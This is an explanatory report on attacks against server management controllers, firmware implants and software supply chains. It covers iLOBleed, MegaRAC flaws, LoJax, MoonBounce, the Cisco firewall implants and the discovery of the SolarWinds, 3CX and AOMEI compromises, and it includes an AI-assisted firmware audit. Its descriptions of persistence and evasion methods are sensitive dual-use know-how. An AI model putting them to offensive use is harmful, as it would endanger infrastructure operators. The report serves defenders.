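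The implant could be detected from the controller's login page, because HPE had redesigned the page and the attackers had not copied the new design. Eclypsium's *The iLOBleed Implant* includes a picture of an infected controller that reports version 2.55 but displays the login page from version 2.30. Amnpardaz and Critical Insight both warned that the attackers could fix this mistake once they read about it, so the test would not stay reliable for long.

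Owners could not easily check the firmware because HPE did not let them read it. The researchers had to exploit old flaws in the controller to make a copy. Amnpardaz released a free scanner in January 2022, but it relied on the same kind of flaws and might have voided the warranty. Critical Insight advised against using it and suggested asking HPE for help instead.

### Whether the 2017 patch was enough

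HPE (2022) replied in a notice on 6 January that it had fixed the flaw in 2017 and that iLO 5, the next generation, was not affected. A week later, an Amnpardaz employee answered in a thread on HPE's forum, *More information on iLOBleed Rootkit* (2022), that patched servers were still at risk for two reasons. If the implant was already there, it would fake the upgrade. If the owner had upgraded first, an attacker could reinstall older firmware, install the implant through the old flaw, and make the controller look up to date again.

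The two replies are mostly compatible, since HPE was describing the flaw and Amnpardaz was describing the attack. They differ on the newer Gen10 servers, which use iLO 5. The employee said that the attacks had affected the firmware of fully patched servers, including some Gen10 machines, but that the company had found the lasting implant only in iLO 4. Gen10 servers have a root of trust, a fixed hardware component that checks firmware before it runs, but Eclypsium still considered them vulnerable if their owners allowed downgrades. HPE had provided a setting to prevent downgrades on these servers, but customers had to switch it on.

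Many owners did respond to the news. Volunteers at DIVD, a Dutch group that scans the internet for security flaws and warns the owners, found 8,315 addresses with vulnerable iLO systems on 1 January 2022. Only 281 remained on 15 February, according to *Report DIVD-2021-00039* (Janssen, 2022). That is a 97% fall in six weeks, but these were exposed controllers, not infected ones, and some owners may have disconnected theirs instead of upgrading. A scan that relied on version numbers would also have counted an infected controller as repaired, because the implant displayed the new version's number.

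Nobody has publicly identified the attackers. Amnpardaz inferred from the cost of the malware that the attackers were an advanced group of the kind states usually support. SecurityWeek noted that the United States and Israel were suspected of earlier cyberattacks on Iran, which is at most evidence of a motive. Amnpardaz did not name the victims.

It is also unclear how the attackers reached the controllers. They could have come in through the management network or through the server's operating system, using an administrator's account. Amnpardaz pointed out that attackers could use the second route to infect even a controller with no network cable. Almost all the public evidence comes from this one company. HPE confirmed the flaw, but its notice does not independently confirm the attacks.

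### One supplier's code in many brands

The iLOBleed attackers wrote their implant for one company's controllers. Many other server makers use MegaRAC, controller software from the American company AMI, so a flaw in it can affect competing brands at once. SecurityWeek reported that millions of devices contain AMI's controllers, including some made by Asus, HPE, Huawei, Inspur, Lenovo and Nvidia. It also listed Dell, but according to BeyondMachines' *Critical authentication bypass vulnerability in AMI MegaRAC BMC software*, Dell said its servers use its own software and were not affected by the flaw described below.

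In March 2025 Eclypsium disclosed a MegaRAC flaw (CVE-2024-54085) that let anyone who could reach the controller's management interface take full control without a password. Eclypsium's *Remotely Exploitable AMI Vulnerabilities Introduce Risk In Cloud Infrastructure Supply Chain* confirmed the flaw in products from HPE, Asus and ASRock Rack, and Eclypsium expected it to affect more than a dozen manufacturers. The flaw closely resembled one from 2023 that AMI had fixed. Eclypsium could not tell whether that fix had been incomplete or a later change had caused the new flaw.

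Eclypsium warned that an intruder could use the flaw to install malicious firmware, damage a server with excessive voltage or keep it restarting indefinitely. It thought an intruder who had taken over one controller might attack the others on the same management network, and keep thousands of servers restarting until staff reached them in person. The intruder would need a way into each of the other controllers, such as the same flaw or a shared password. No attack on that scale is publicly known.

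A fix for shared code takes time to reach the servers that run it. AMI released its patch on 11 March 2025, but each manufacturer had to build it into its own firmware before customers could install it. Customers then had to take their servers out of service to install it. HPE had an update by 20 March. BeyondMachines dates Lenovo's to 17 April, although The Hacker News (2025) listed it as available in March. While customers wait for their manufacturer's version, attackers can study the versions already published to work out the flaw.

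On 25 June 2025 CISA (2025) added the flaw to its list of flaws that attackers are known to have used. Federal agencies had until 16 July to deal with it, according to NVD's *CVE-2024-54085*, an entry in the US government's database of flaws. Eclypsium says it was the first management-controller flaw on the list. CISA cited evidence of active exploitation but did not name an attacker or a victim, so the listing shows only that somebody had used the flaw, not whether they were spying, stealing or causing damage.

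A flaw in code that many management controllers share gives an attacker wide reach without necessarily causing wide collateral damage. A tampered update goes to every customer who installs it, whereas an attacker who exploits a flaw can choose which controllers to attack. The main drawback for a government is that its own data centres may contain the same code, so keeping the flaw secret in order to use it would also leave its own servers unprotected.

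Like AMI, OpenBMC is a shared source of controller software, and it is free. Moore lists Supermicro, Dell, Nvidia, the Chinese company H3C and the largest cloud companies among those that build on it. In September 2026, Moore's company, runZero, disclosed critical flaws in OpenBMC in todb's *Lights Out* (2026).

### How many controllers are exposed

In August 2026 Moore presented a survey of management devices that answered over the public internet. He found 126,151 hosts, but more than a fifth were decoys that defenders and researchers had set up to attract attackers.

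| Type of host | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Management controllers | 83,659 | 66.3% |
| Decoys | 27,796 | 22.0% |
| Unidentified | 6,754 | 5.4% |
| Other management devices, such as remote power switches | 7,942 | 6.3% |

Many owners probably don't know their controllers are exposed. On many servers, the controller and the server share one network port. After a reset or an error, the controller can pick up an address on whatever network that port is connected to (Kerner 2026, *Out of band, out of mind*). Some of the exposed machines hold a million dollars' worth of graphics chips.

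Moore also examined 130,448 devices on internal company networks, using data from runZero's customers. He estimated how many devices an intruder could take over without a password, through either previously known flaws or those his team had just found.

| | Public internet | Internal networks |
|---|---|---|
| With flaws already known | 2.0% | 8.3% |
| With the new flaws added | 22.9% | 29.2% |

The public figures look better partly because Moore kept the decoys in the total. Without them, the 22.9% would be about 29%, almost the same as on internal networks. The internal sample may not be typical, since it covers only companies that bought a product for finding such weaknesses. But the internal figure matters more for a well-run data centre, whose controllers should not be on the internet. It suggests that an intruder who got inside would often find controllers easy to take over.

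Other counts support the general picture but not the exact numbers. *A 13-year-old flaw is exposing tens of thousands of data center management systems* (Plumb, 2026) reports that researchers at Lava found more than 36,000 exposed controllers with a flaw that makes their passwords easier to guess. Moore counted about 24,000 with what appears to be the same flaw. The counts may differ because the researchers scanned or treated decoys differently.

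### What an AI-assisted audit costs

Moore's team used AI models to find the new flaws. The team collected 282 versions of firmware from 40 vendors and converted much of it back into readable code. The models then looked for possible flaws and tried to refute each one, and the team repeated this process for weeks. Most of the suggested flaws were wrong. The team tested the more promising ones on simulated controllers or real servers and confirmed 123 findings across 31 vendors. It rated nine as critical and 14 as high risk.

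In one month, the audit used 38 billion tokens, the small pieces of text that AI companies charge by. At an average price of $1 per million tokens, for example, that would cost $38,000, or about $310 per finding. The real price could be several times higher or lower, and the estimate excludes wages and test equipment. Half the tokens went on measuring how common the problems were, only 5% on unpacking and analysing the firmware, and 6% on developing ways to exploit the flaws.

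Human work may now be the larger expense, since Moore described sorting and investigating the suggestions as the real cost of the audit. A team that used only one model would probably have missed some problems. When the team gave eight models the same firmware, all eight found six of its twelve listed problems, but two problems were each found by only one model.

Large intelligence agencies could already pay experts to do this work, so cheaper searches probably matter more for smaller states and criminal groups. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure*, an earlier study by specialists, found 18 flaws and produced nine working exploits. Moore's total is not directly comparable, because it includes 100 findings of medium risk or lower. The number of vendors that one team could cover is more notable.

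Vendors can use the same methods to find flaws before attackers do. But they still have to write a fix for each product and persuade customers to install it, and AI has not obviously made this faster. Most of the flaws Moore presented had no patch in August 2026, according to Kerner.

An implant like iLOBleed is hard to build even when flaws are easy to find. Most of the 123 findings are useful only to someone who already has a login. Moore also found it hard to turn control of the controller into lasting changes to its firmware, and harder still to move from there into the server itself. An attacker who wants to stay hidden for years would still need a lot of skill, but one who only wants to switch off or erase servers once could use the controller's normal functions.

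### Keeping controllers on their own network

The standard defence is to put controllers on a separate network that only a few administrators can reach. Hulshof's *DIVD-2021-00039* recommended this after iLOBleed, along with blocking firmware downgrades where possible. Critical Insight advised owners to stop the management network from sending traffic to the internet or to the rest of the company. Blocking that traffic would make it harder for an attacker to send commands to an implant, but would not stop an implant already set to erase disks at intervals.

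A separate management network does not protect the controller from an intruder who comes through the server. On many machines, someone with full control of the operating system can change the controller's settings or firmware without a controller password. The intruder may then be able to move from that controller to others on the management network. runZero's *Lights Out BMC Research* warns that the new flaws could let attackers bypass network separation in this way.

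Moore therefore recommends closing the internal connection between server and controller as well, as some companies that rent out whole servers already do. He also recommends giving each controller its own small network where possible, so that an intruder in one cannot reach the next. But administrators need to manage thousands of controllers together, so some central system must still reach them all. An attacker who took over that system would have the same kind of power as the intruder in Stryker's console.

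Operators also need to check passwords, even on controllers with current firmware. Moore found 694 HPE controllers at 84 organisations that still used the password printed on the factory label. Of these, 269 ran the last firmware HPE released for iLO 4.

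## How does firmware malware survive a wiped disk?

Wiping a disk erases only its ordinary storage area, so malware in the firmware of the main board or the drive itself can return after an administrator reinstalls everything. The iLOBleed attackers used the management controller this way. Other attackers, most of whom probably worked for states, have used boot firmware, disk firmware and the startup code of network equipment.

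### What a wipe misses

Boot firmware is software stored in a chip on the main board. It runs as soon as the computer is switched on, prepares the hardware and then loads the operating system. Malicious code in this chip can copy malware to the disk at every start or put it directly into memory, so wiping or replacing the disk doesn't remove the infection. The owner has to rewrite the chip or replace the main board.

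A disk drive has its own processor and firmware, which control what data the computer receives when it reads from the drive. Malicious firmware could return altered startup code or hide a storage area from the operating system. Formatting the drive leaves this firmware in place. The firmware is also hard to check, because the computer has to rely on that same firmware to provide a copy. Kaspersky concluded that it was easier and cheaper to throw away a suspect drive.

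Firewalls and routers also have a small program, the boot loader, that runs before their main software. An upgrade may replace the main software but not the boot loader, so malicious code in the loader survives.

### The Equation Group and disk drives

Kaspersky's *Equation Group* (2015) describes two modules that a very skilled espionage group used to reprogram disk firmware. Both could also give the group's other malware access to a hidden storage area. Their timestamps, which a developer can fake, date them to 2010 and 2013. The older module worked on six categories of drive and the newer one on twelve, including drives from Seagate, Western Digital, Samsung and Toshiba.

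Before it used these modules, the group broke into computers with a worm, infected USB sticks, attacks on visitors to certain websites, and CDs it had tampered with in the post. For example, some people who had attended a scientific conference in Houston received a CD of the proceedings that also carried the group's malware. The attackers usually installed a small program first to check whether the victim was of interest. If so, they installed a larger one, to which they could add the disk module.

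Kaspersky counted more than 500 victims of the group but found only a few targeted with the disk module. A Kaspersky researcher told Threatpost that the module was "an ultimate persistence mechanism", though replacing the drive removes it. trulycrisp's *Drive Firmware Security* points out that Kaspersky documented the installers but not the firmware they installed. The group clearly had tools to reprogram drives, but there is less public evidence of what the reprogrammed drives did.

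Kaspersky did not attribute the group to any state. The Christian Science Monitor's *Did the NSA embed spyware in your computer?* reflects the common suspicion that the group belonged to the NSA, and there is good circumstantial evidence for this. The group's worm used two previously unknown flaws before they appeared in Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges. A leaked NSA catalogue lists a product called IRATEMONK that implants malware in disk firmware.

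### LoJax and MoonBounce

The makers of the LoJax malware copied the design of LoJack, a legitimate product from Absolute Software that helps owners find stolen laptops. LoJack has to survive a thief wiping the disk, so part of it sits in the boot firmware and reinstalls the rest. ESET's *LoJax* (2018) describes how attackers altered an old version of LoJack's small Windows program, or agent, to contact their own servers, then wrote a firmware implant to install it.

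Each time the computer started, the implant wrote two files to the Windows disk and changed a setting so that Windows would run one of them. That program set up the agent to run in the background, then changed the setting back. The agent could download more malware, though ESET never saw it do so.

ESET confirmed the firmware implant on at least one computer. It found the altered agent at several organisations, mostly government bodies in the Balkans and in central and eastern Europe, but thought most of these copies had arrived without the implant. The attackers probably installed the implant through a backdoor they already had. ESET found their tools for copying and rewriting firmware on the same computer at different times, which suggests they took a copy, tested their changes elsewhere and came back. The rewriting tool would have failed on a modern, properly configured machine.

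ESET linked LoJax with high confidence to Sednit, also known as APT28 or Fancy Bear, because the malware shared servers with the group's earlier operations and appeared alongside its other tools. ESET does not attribute attacks to states, but iZOOlogic (2018), a security company, describes the group as Russian.

MoonBounce, which Kaspersky reported in January 2022, was harder to spot. Its makers altered an existing boot firmware component, whereas the LoJax attackers had added a new one. The malicious code passed from one stage of startup to the next until it was running inside Windows, and it left no files on the disk. It then tried to download another program, which Kaspersky could not obtain.

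Kaspersky found the implant on one machine and other malware from the attackers on several computers in the same network. The company did not know how the attackers had altered the firmware but assumed they had done it remotely. The attackers used their commands to move between machines and copy out information, which suggested espionage.

Kaspersky attributed MoonBounce with medium to high confidence to APT41, or to a group close to it. The evidence included malware that only APT41 was known to use and a certificate that also appeared on servers the FBI had tied to the group. Kaspersky calls APT41 Chinese-speaking, while SecurityWeek says it spies for the Chinese state. Computer Weekly lists Barium as another name for APT41, so APT41 may be the group that Kaspersky tentatively linked to the ASUS attack.

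### Cisco firewalls

In September 2025 the American and British governments disclosed an implant in Cisco firewalls, which control the traffic between an organisation's network and the internet. *RayInitiator & LINE VIPER* (2025), from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), explains that attackers put the implant, RayInitiator, in the boot loader of ASA 5500-X models, where it survived restarts and firmware upgrades. These models date from 2012 and do not check their startup code. The devices NCSC examined had been fully patched.

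RayInitiator's main purpose was to let the attackers load a second program, LINE VIPER, into the firewall's memory whenever they wanted. With LINE VIPER, they could copy traffic, record administrators' commands, suppress chosen log messages and let their own devices past the VPN login.

CISA's *ED 25-03*, an emergency order to federal agencies, called the campaign "widespread" but gave no number of victims. The attackers got in through previously unknown flaws, and Cisco believed they had been able to alter the firewalls' startup code since at least 2024. CISA gave agencies until the next day to check their internet-facing ASA firewalls. Agencies also had to disconnect the oldest models within five days unless they could show a critical need for them.

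A successor, FIRESTARTER, became public in April 2026. It runs on newer Cisco firewalls, and the attackers installed it through the same flaws before the owners applied the September 2025 fixes. According to Cisco (2026), those fixes did not remove it. Cisco Talos explains that when the firewall receives an ordinary restart command, the malware saves a copy of itself and adds that copy to the list of programs that run at startup. Pulling out the power cord removes the malware because it has no time to save the copy.

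FIRESTARTER lives in the firewall's operating system, so it is not strictly firmware malware. CISA had said in 2025 that Secure Boot on Firepower models, one of the newer product lines, would detect changes like RayInitiator's. That check may have pushed the attackers towards a weaker method, though one that still survived an ordinary upgrade.

CISA's *FIRESTARTER Backdoor* reports a successful infection only on a Firepower device. CyberScoop reported that the device belonged to a US federal agency. Checking for other infections took much more work. FedRAMP (2026), the US programme that approves cloud services for government use, gave its providers six days to act and report. SecurityWeek (2026) reported that agencies had to cut the power to affected models by 30 April.

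Cisco Talos attributes FIRESTARTER to UAT-4356, the group behind an earlier state-sponsored campaign, but does not name the state. Field Effect, a security company, says others have linked the group to China. That is weak evidence against China, which neither Cisco nor the two governments accused in their technical reports.

| Case | Where the code sat | Known victims | Suspected state | Way in | What it survives |
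|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equation Group | Disk firmware | A few | United States | The group's other malware | Formatting and reinstalling, though the implanted firmware is undocumented |
| LoJax | Boot firmware | At least one | Russia | Probably an existing backdoor | Reinstalling Windows and replacing the disk |
| MoonBounce | Boot firmware | One | China | Unknown; probably remote | Formatting or replacing the disk |
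| RayInitiator | Boot loader of older Cisco firewalls | No public count | China (weak evidence) | Previously unknown flaws | Restarts and firmware upgrades |
| FIRESTARTER | Operating system of newer Cisco firewalls | At least one | China (weak evidence) | The same flaws, before the owner fixed them | Ordinary restarts and upgrades, but not a power cut |

### Rare, or rarely seen?

Attackers have reasons to use firmware implants sparingly. Kaspersky says that each model of disk drive is different, so writing replacement firmware is slow and expensive, and requires the manufacturer's internal documents. Boot firmware is more standardised, and the LoJax attackers saved effort by using part of a free utility and code leaked from the surveillance company Hacking Team. They still had to adapt their rewriting tool to one version of the firmware. A mistake can also stop a computer from starting,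 which would alert its owner.

Most attackers don't need to take these risks, because ordinary malware is often enough. ESET thought Sednit reserved its implant for important organisations and machines where it would work.

Few boot-firmware implants have been found at least partly because they are rare. Kaspersky's products had been scanning boot firmware since early 2019, yet MoonBounce was only the third publicly known implant in the main board's firmware chip, after LoJax and MosaicRegressor (which Kaspersky reported in 2020). The Equation Group also seems to have used its disk module sparingly. The module's installer was an ordinary Windows file that antivirus software could find, and it turned up at only a few of more than 500 victims, although the attackers may have deleted it elsewhere.

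But these searches covered only some machines. ESET confirmed its LoJax case with a new boot firmware scanner, which checked only its customers' computers. Disk firmware has had less attention, with no comparable survey. MoonBounce, found on one machine, shows that an implant can avoid leaving files for ordinary antivirus software to find. SecurityWeek also called it an ominous sign that firmware implants may already be widespread, but one infected machine is poor evidence for that.

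Firmware infections are most likely to be undercounted on network equipment, because owners usually can't install antivirus software on it. *China's 'Fire Ant' campaign used compromised Cisco routers as platform for more attacks* (Greig, 2026) describes hackers who used routers and login servers to steal passwords while hiding their activity. Investigators have not shown that this group's malware persists in firmware, but they warned that many organisations overlook such equipment.

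Implants in the boot firmware of ordinary computers are probably rare, while those in network equipment are probably more common than the public cases suggest. Little is known about how common they are in disk firmware. AI clusters may be more attractive targets than offices. An office may have dozens of computer models, but a cluster operator buys thousands of nearly identical servers, so attackers could reuse an implant built for one model on many machines.

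### What each defence covers

A root of trust checks the vendor's signature on the firmware. Because it is fixed in hardware, an intruder who rewrites the firmware chip can't change that check. ESET gives Intel's Boot Guard, available since 2013, as an example, and says that if properly configured it would have kept the LoJax victim's computer from starting.

ESET says that Secure Boot on ordinary PCs would not have stopped LoJax. That version of Secure Boot checks the software that the boot firmware loads, but does not check the firmware chip itself. Cisco's feature of the same name seems to check more, since CISA expected it to detect altered startup code. Buyers therefore need to ask which code a product checks and where the check begins.

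A root of trust helps only if the manufacturer includes it and configures it correctly. The MoonBounce victim's machine, for example, did not support Boot Guard. A check on the boot firmware may also not cover the firmware of disks and network cards. If the check stops a server from starting, it blocks the implant and any spying, but the server is still out of action, which might be enough for a saboteur.

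Measured startup records what runs but doesn't block it. Each stage of startup hashes the next stage before running it and stores the hash in a security chip called a Trusted Platform Module (TPM). Later software can add to the record but can't rewrite it. In remote attestation, the chip signs the record and the computer sends it to a separate server, which compares it with a list of expected values. One server can check thousands of machines and identify any whose startup didn't match those values.

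This works only if the code that takes the first measurement is genuine, so it also needs a root of trust. The operator has to keep the list of expected values current, because every legitimate firmware update changes them. If the list is often out of date, staff may start to ignore the warnings. Measured startup also reveals little about what happens afterwards. It could have detected RayInitiator in the boot loader, but not LINE VIPER, which the attackers loaded into memory once the firewall was running.

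A recovery image is a clean copy of the firmware, kept in protected storage, that a machine can use to repair itself. It can fix servers that fail to start, but something has to detect the tampering first. An old image may also contain the flaw that let the attackers in. Stolen passwords also still work after the firmware is restored. Cisco told owners of compromised firewalls to replace all their passwords, certificates and keys as well as the software.

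### If the vendor delivers the implant

Investigators have not traced any of these implants to a vendor's official update. Where they know or suspect how the attackers got in, the attackers first broke into the machine or its network and then installed the implant. Even the ASUS attackers, who controlled an updater that could install boot firmware, are not known to have altered any.

Most of these defences would be much weaker against a tampered firmware update. If an intruder changed the code in the vendor's build system, the vendor would sign the update and the root of trust would accept it. Remote attestation would probably pass it too, because the list of expected values usually comes from the vendor. Some machines would save the tampered version as their new recovery image. The vendor would have to catch the change, for example by comparing separate builds, as SolarWinds now does.

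Manufacturers shipped many laptops with Absolute Software's LoJack agent already in the firmware, inactive until the owner switched it on. In 2014 researchers reported that the agent did not verify the server it contacted, so anyone who took over that connection could run programs on the laptop. Absolute Software says recent versions do not have this weakness.

Spies have good reason to prefer an ordinary break-in to a tampered update, since they can tailor the implant to one victim and give nobody else a copy to study. The attackers behind RayInitiator built different identifying codes into each victim's version. A saboteur who wanted to disable thousands of identical servers might prefer a tampered update, because they wouldn't have to install the implant on each one. But the saboteur would first have to get into the vendor's firmware build system, and other owners of the same model would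 receive the update too.

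## How were the compromises discovered?

Vendors rarely discovered these compromises themselves. They usually learned of them from a security company after a customer's computer behaved unusually. In several cases, people had noticed an earlier sign but attributed it to a harmless cause.

The table counts dwell time from when tampered code first reached customers, because for some attacks nobody knows when the attackers entered the vendor's network. Counting from the break-in would give longer times. The SolarWinds figure would be about 23 months, since GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2022), a report by Congress's audit office, dates the intrusion to as early as January 2019. The Notepad++ figure ends at the date of the developer's public account because that attack has no single discovery date.

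| Case | First tampered code | Discovery | Dwell time | Who found it | Sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M.E.Doc | 14 April 2017 | 27 June 2017 | 2.5 months | The wiper's victims; ESET then found the backdoor | Destroyed data |
| ASUS | June 2018 or earlier | 29 January 2019 | About 7 months or more | Kaspersky | Unusual code in a signed updater |
| SolarWinds | March 2020 | December 2020 | About 9 months | FireEye | An unknown phone on an employee's account |
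| X_TRADER | November 2021 | By April 2023 | About 17 months | Mandiant | Traces found while investigating 3CX |
| 3CX | March 2023 | 29 March 2023 | Under 4 weeks | Security companies | Alerts about the program's behaviour |
| Notepad++ | June 2025 | Public in early 2026 | At least 6 months | Outside researchers and the developer | Redirected updates |
| AOMEI | April 2026 | June 2026 | About 2 months | ManageEngine | A backup program installing a remote-control tool |

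### Signs that people explained away

FireEye discovered the SolarWinds backdoor after an alert that someone had registered a second phone to an employee's account to receive login codes. Mandia (2021) told Congress in *Prepared Statement of Kevin Mandia, CEO of FireEye, Inc* that the alert came in late November 2020. Such alerts are common when a popular new phone comes out, but FireEye checked and found that the employee had not registered the phone.

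At that point FireEye knew only that it had an intruder. More than 100 employees worked on the investigation, and they examined one of FireEye's SolarWinds servers only after following almost every other lead. They then took all of Orion apart and found the backdoor. According to Urgent Communications' *SolarWinds attackers lurked for ‘several months’ in FireEye’s network*, the attackers worked for a few hours and then stayed away for as long as a week, which gave FireEye little activity to notice.

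The US Justice Department had seen a sign of the same attack six months earlier. *SolarWinds Detected Six Months Earlier* (Schneier, 2023) quotes a WIRED report that in late May 2020 a department server running a trial version of Orion contacted an unfamiliar system on the internet. The department called in Mandiant and Microsoft, and SolarWinds' engineers searched their code for a flaw that an intruder could have used. They found none, because the malicious code was never in the source. The investigators and SolarWinds stopped communicating in July, and the department bought Orion in August.

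Others had also come close to discovering the compromise. SecurityWeek reported that in June and July 2020 the security company Volexity was investigating a break-in at a think tank and suspected the think tank's SolarWinds server, but could not establish how the attackers had got in. The think tank had restarted the affected machines several times, which erased evidence from their memory. SolarWinds' *New Findings From Our Investigation of SUNBURST* describes two earlier customer complaints that the company now thought might be related. One involved two outside security companies and may have been the Justice Department's. The other came in November 2020.

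Each investigation began with one suspicious server and no proof. Someone who knew about two or three of these investigations would have had a much better reason to examine Orion closely. FireEye, which eventually found the backdoor, owned Mandiant at the time and so had already investigated one of the victims. Mandia asked Congress for a confidential way to share such reports, because companies fear that admitting to a breach will bring lawsuits and bad publicity.

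Some ASUS customers also noticed suspicious updates. In June 2018 a Reddit user posted a picture of a "critical" update with no name or version number. Other users sent a file to VirusTotal, a website that checks files with many antivirus products, but Kaspersky found that they had sent the genuine Live Update program instead of the file it had downloaded. Another user described a similar update in September, and ASUS's American account suggested a virus scan. Kaspersky could not confirm that the June or September user had received the tampered file. It discovered the attack the following January, after introducing a new tool that looks for anomalies in legitimate programs, according to TechHQ's *Asus breach highlights software supply chain risk*.

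The warning at 3CX was much clearer. On 22 March 2023 the security company SentinelOne (2023) began to see many more alerts about the behaviour of 3CX's telephone program, and a customer asked about them on 3CX's forum the same day. 3CX took no action for a week (Goodin, 2023, *3CX knew its app was flagged as malicious but took no action*). Its chief executive said that staff had checked the program on VirusTotal, got an all-clear and concluded that the alert was false. They repeated the check a few days later with the same result (Vumetric, 2023, *3CX thought supply chain attack was a false positive*). An all-clear from VirusTotal shows only that the antivirus products it uses did not recognise the file, and they often miss malware that is only days old.

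AOMEI also misread its first warning. ManageEngine's software recorded suspicious activity at two customers on 28 May 2026. One of them reported it to ManageEngine on 7 June, and ManageEngine warned AOMEI that month. Martin and Greig report that, according to ManageEngine, AOMEI first blamed someone intercepting its updates in transit. AOMEI says it fixed some possible weaknesses but could not find the cause. The attackers struck at least twice more. The last confirmed attack was on 20 July, nearly eight weeks after the first alerts. AOMEI found traces of the attackers only after ManageEngine told it exactly when one of the changes had occurred.

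### Why valid signatures did not help

The tampered files from SolarWinds, ASUS and 3CX all carried the vendor's valid signature, so checking signatures would not have revealed the tampering. Kaspersky thought the ASUS signatures were one reason the attack stayed hidden for so long.

The ASUS updater might still have rejected the tampered files if it had accepted only the certificate ASUS was using for Live Update, instead of any valid ASUS certificate. After Kaspersky's warning, ASUS supplied its archive of Live Update versions from 2018, and these carried different certificates from the tampered files. This stricter check would not have helped at SolarWinds, where the tampered program went through the vendor's normal release process.

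Ordinary signature checks could have stopped the attacks on Notepad++ and AOMEI, whose updaters did not make them properly.

### Checks that could have caught the tampering

A build is reproducible if the same source code always produces exactly the same program. Many builds aren't reproducible, because the build system adds details such as the date or the names of folders on the machine. Once a vendor removes these details, it can build the program on separate machines and compare the hashes. If the hashes differ, something has interfered with at least one of the builds.

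SolarWinds' comparison of three separate builds uses this idea. Outsiders can also run the test on open-source software, but Orion's customers did not have its source code and would have had to trust SolarWinds to run the test. Reproducible builds would have done little against the AOMEI attackers, who changed the settings files that the backup program fetched and left the program itself unchanged.

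**Comparing what customers receive.** ASUS's archive contained no infected versions, so the tampered files customers had downloaded matched nothing in it. A vendor can automate this comparison by publishing the hash of every release in a public log that allows additions but no edits. The updater then rejects any file whose hash is not in the log. An attacker would have to add the malicious file's hash to the log, where the vendor could notice a release it had not made.

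Such a log could have revealed the ASUS and Notepad++ attacks, because the malicious files were not the official release. It would not have revealed the SolarWinds or 3CX attacks, where the official release was itself malicious. Someone could also download updates at intervals and compare them, but this works badly against brief attacks. Hourly checks of AOMEI's server would have had only an 8% to 17% chance of detecting a change that lasted five to ten minutes.

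**Monitoring what updated software does** has the best track record of these checks. In the 3CX case, SentinelOne's product detected the tampered installers by their behaviour and blocked them, even though their signatures were valid. In the AOMEI case, the malicious installer had deleted itself before anyone investigated, and VirusTotal had no record of it. But ManageEngine's software had logged which program started which, and where each file had come from. Santharam and colleagues used these logs to work out that AOMEI's own program had fetched the malware and run it from a folder meant for pop-up adverts.

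It is hard to decide which alerts matter. Backup and network-monitoring programs have to read many files and contact their vendor regularly, so malicious activity can look like normal operation. The Justice Department noticed SUNBURST's disguised traffic but could not explain it. Monitoring therefore needs people with the time and skill to investigate, and a vendor that takes their reports seriously.

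**Delayed installation.** Customers can wait before installing an update so that others may find any problem first. mesazona's *Supply chain attack on 3CX customers* (2023) dates the tampered 3CX versions to after 3 March, and security researchers exposed them on 29 March, so customers who waited four weeks would have avoided them. Even a week's delay might have helped M.E.Doc's customers, because the last backdoored update came out only five days before the wiper and the updates just before it were clean. The wiper might still have reached some of those customers through their networks.

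A customer would have had to delay installing updates by about nine months to avoid the SolarWinds attack, which would leave ordinary security flaws open to other attackers. Waiting also works only if somebody else installs the update first and notices the problem. Waiting makes more sense for new features than for urgent security fixes, but vendors often ship both in the same update.

### Kaseya: a warning before the attack

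In or around April 2021, DIVD, the Dutch group that later scanned for vulnerable HPE controllers, found several serious flaws in Kaseya's VSA product and reported them to the company. At that point, no one was known to have used the flaws against Kaseya's customers. Kaseya was still working on a patch when REvil attacked through one of the flaws on 2 July, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Large-scale ransomware attack via managed service providers likely to have significant impact* (2021).

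Defenders knew about the weakness for roughly three months but about the attack for only hours. Kaseya does not fit in the table because an unexploited flaw is not yet a compromise, so counting from April would give a misleading dwell time.

Mishcon de Reya thought the attackers might have rushed because they knew a patch was coming. The ransom demand was poorly organised compared with the technical work, which fits this explanation, but the firm also considered that the group may have lacked the people to manage so many break-ins quietly. If the attackers did know about the patch, it prompted them to attack before they lost their access. A government with hidden access to a rival's machines could face the same choice if it learned that it was about to lose that access.

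### Quiet access and destruction

Attackers who only wanted access often kept it for months, but destructive attacks became apparent almost at once. In the M.E.Doc case, the backdoor went unrecognised for 74 days, while the wiper was obvious within hours. Viasat's customers lost their connections during the attack, and Stryker's employees found their devices erased the same day.

Victims can notice an attack's damage without finding its source. In May 2017, the XData ransomware came through a backdoor in M.E.Doc, an accounting program. Its few victims could easily see the damage but had no obvious reason to suspect M.E.Doc. The attack should have been a clear warning, yet the vendor released another backdoored update five weeks later.

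For sabotage, the dwell time that matters is the period before the attacker triggers the sabotage, because defenders who find the access then can remove it before it does any harm. After that, they can only limit the damage. A saboteur who needs access for just a few days may face little risk of discovery, but keeping it ready for a future crisis requires avoiding discovery for years, possibly across thousands of customers.

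Discovery can also remove much of that access at once. After FireEye understood SUNBURST, it worked with Microsoft and the internet company GoDaddy to trigger a feature that made the backdoor stop running. Mandia said this made the backdoor much harder for the intruders to use, but did not remove them from networks where they had already gone beyond it.

### The cases nobody found

The median dwell time in the table is about six or seven months, but this is weak evidence of how long a typical attack lasts. Dwell time can only be calculated once an attack is discovered, so the longest-running cases are the most likely to be missing. Suppose ten attacks begin on the same day, and defenders find five after two months and the other five after 30 months. At the end of the first year, the average dwell time would appear to be two months, when the true average is 16 months.

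Several of the known cases nearly went undetected. The SolarWinds attackers removed their code from the company's build system in June 2020, six months before FireEye found the backdoor in copies customers still had. Senator Mark Warner, who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, thought the intrusion would still be undetected if FireEye had not come forward, according to The Record. He also complained that the government's expensive defences had missed it, The Washington Times (2021) reported. Warner cannot know this, but FireEye was an unusual victim because it employed a large team of investigators.

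Investigators found some attacks only because they were already looking at a related one. KrebsOnSecurity (2023) reports that Mandiant told Trading Technologies about the tampered X_TRADER on 11 April 2023. By then, the file had been off the company's website for about eight months, and the tampering might never have been discovered without the 3CX investigation. Kaspersky found the tampered video games by searching for code similar to the ASUS malware.

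Attackers can also influence which cases end up in the record. The AOMEI malware shut down when it found certain security products, so those products were less likely to catch it. Missing records are another problem. GAO found that federal agencies had kept different amounts of data, which limited the evidence investigators could collect after SolarWinds. SC Magazine reported GAO's warning that the intruders might still have undiscovered footholds.

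There could be few or many undiscovered attacks, and the discovered ones give no reliable way to estimate the number. The known dwell times show that skilled attackers can stay hidden for at least 17 months, but they do not establish a maximum.

### Are newer attacks found faster?

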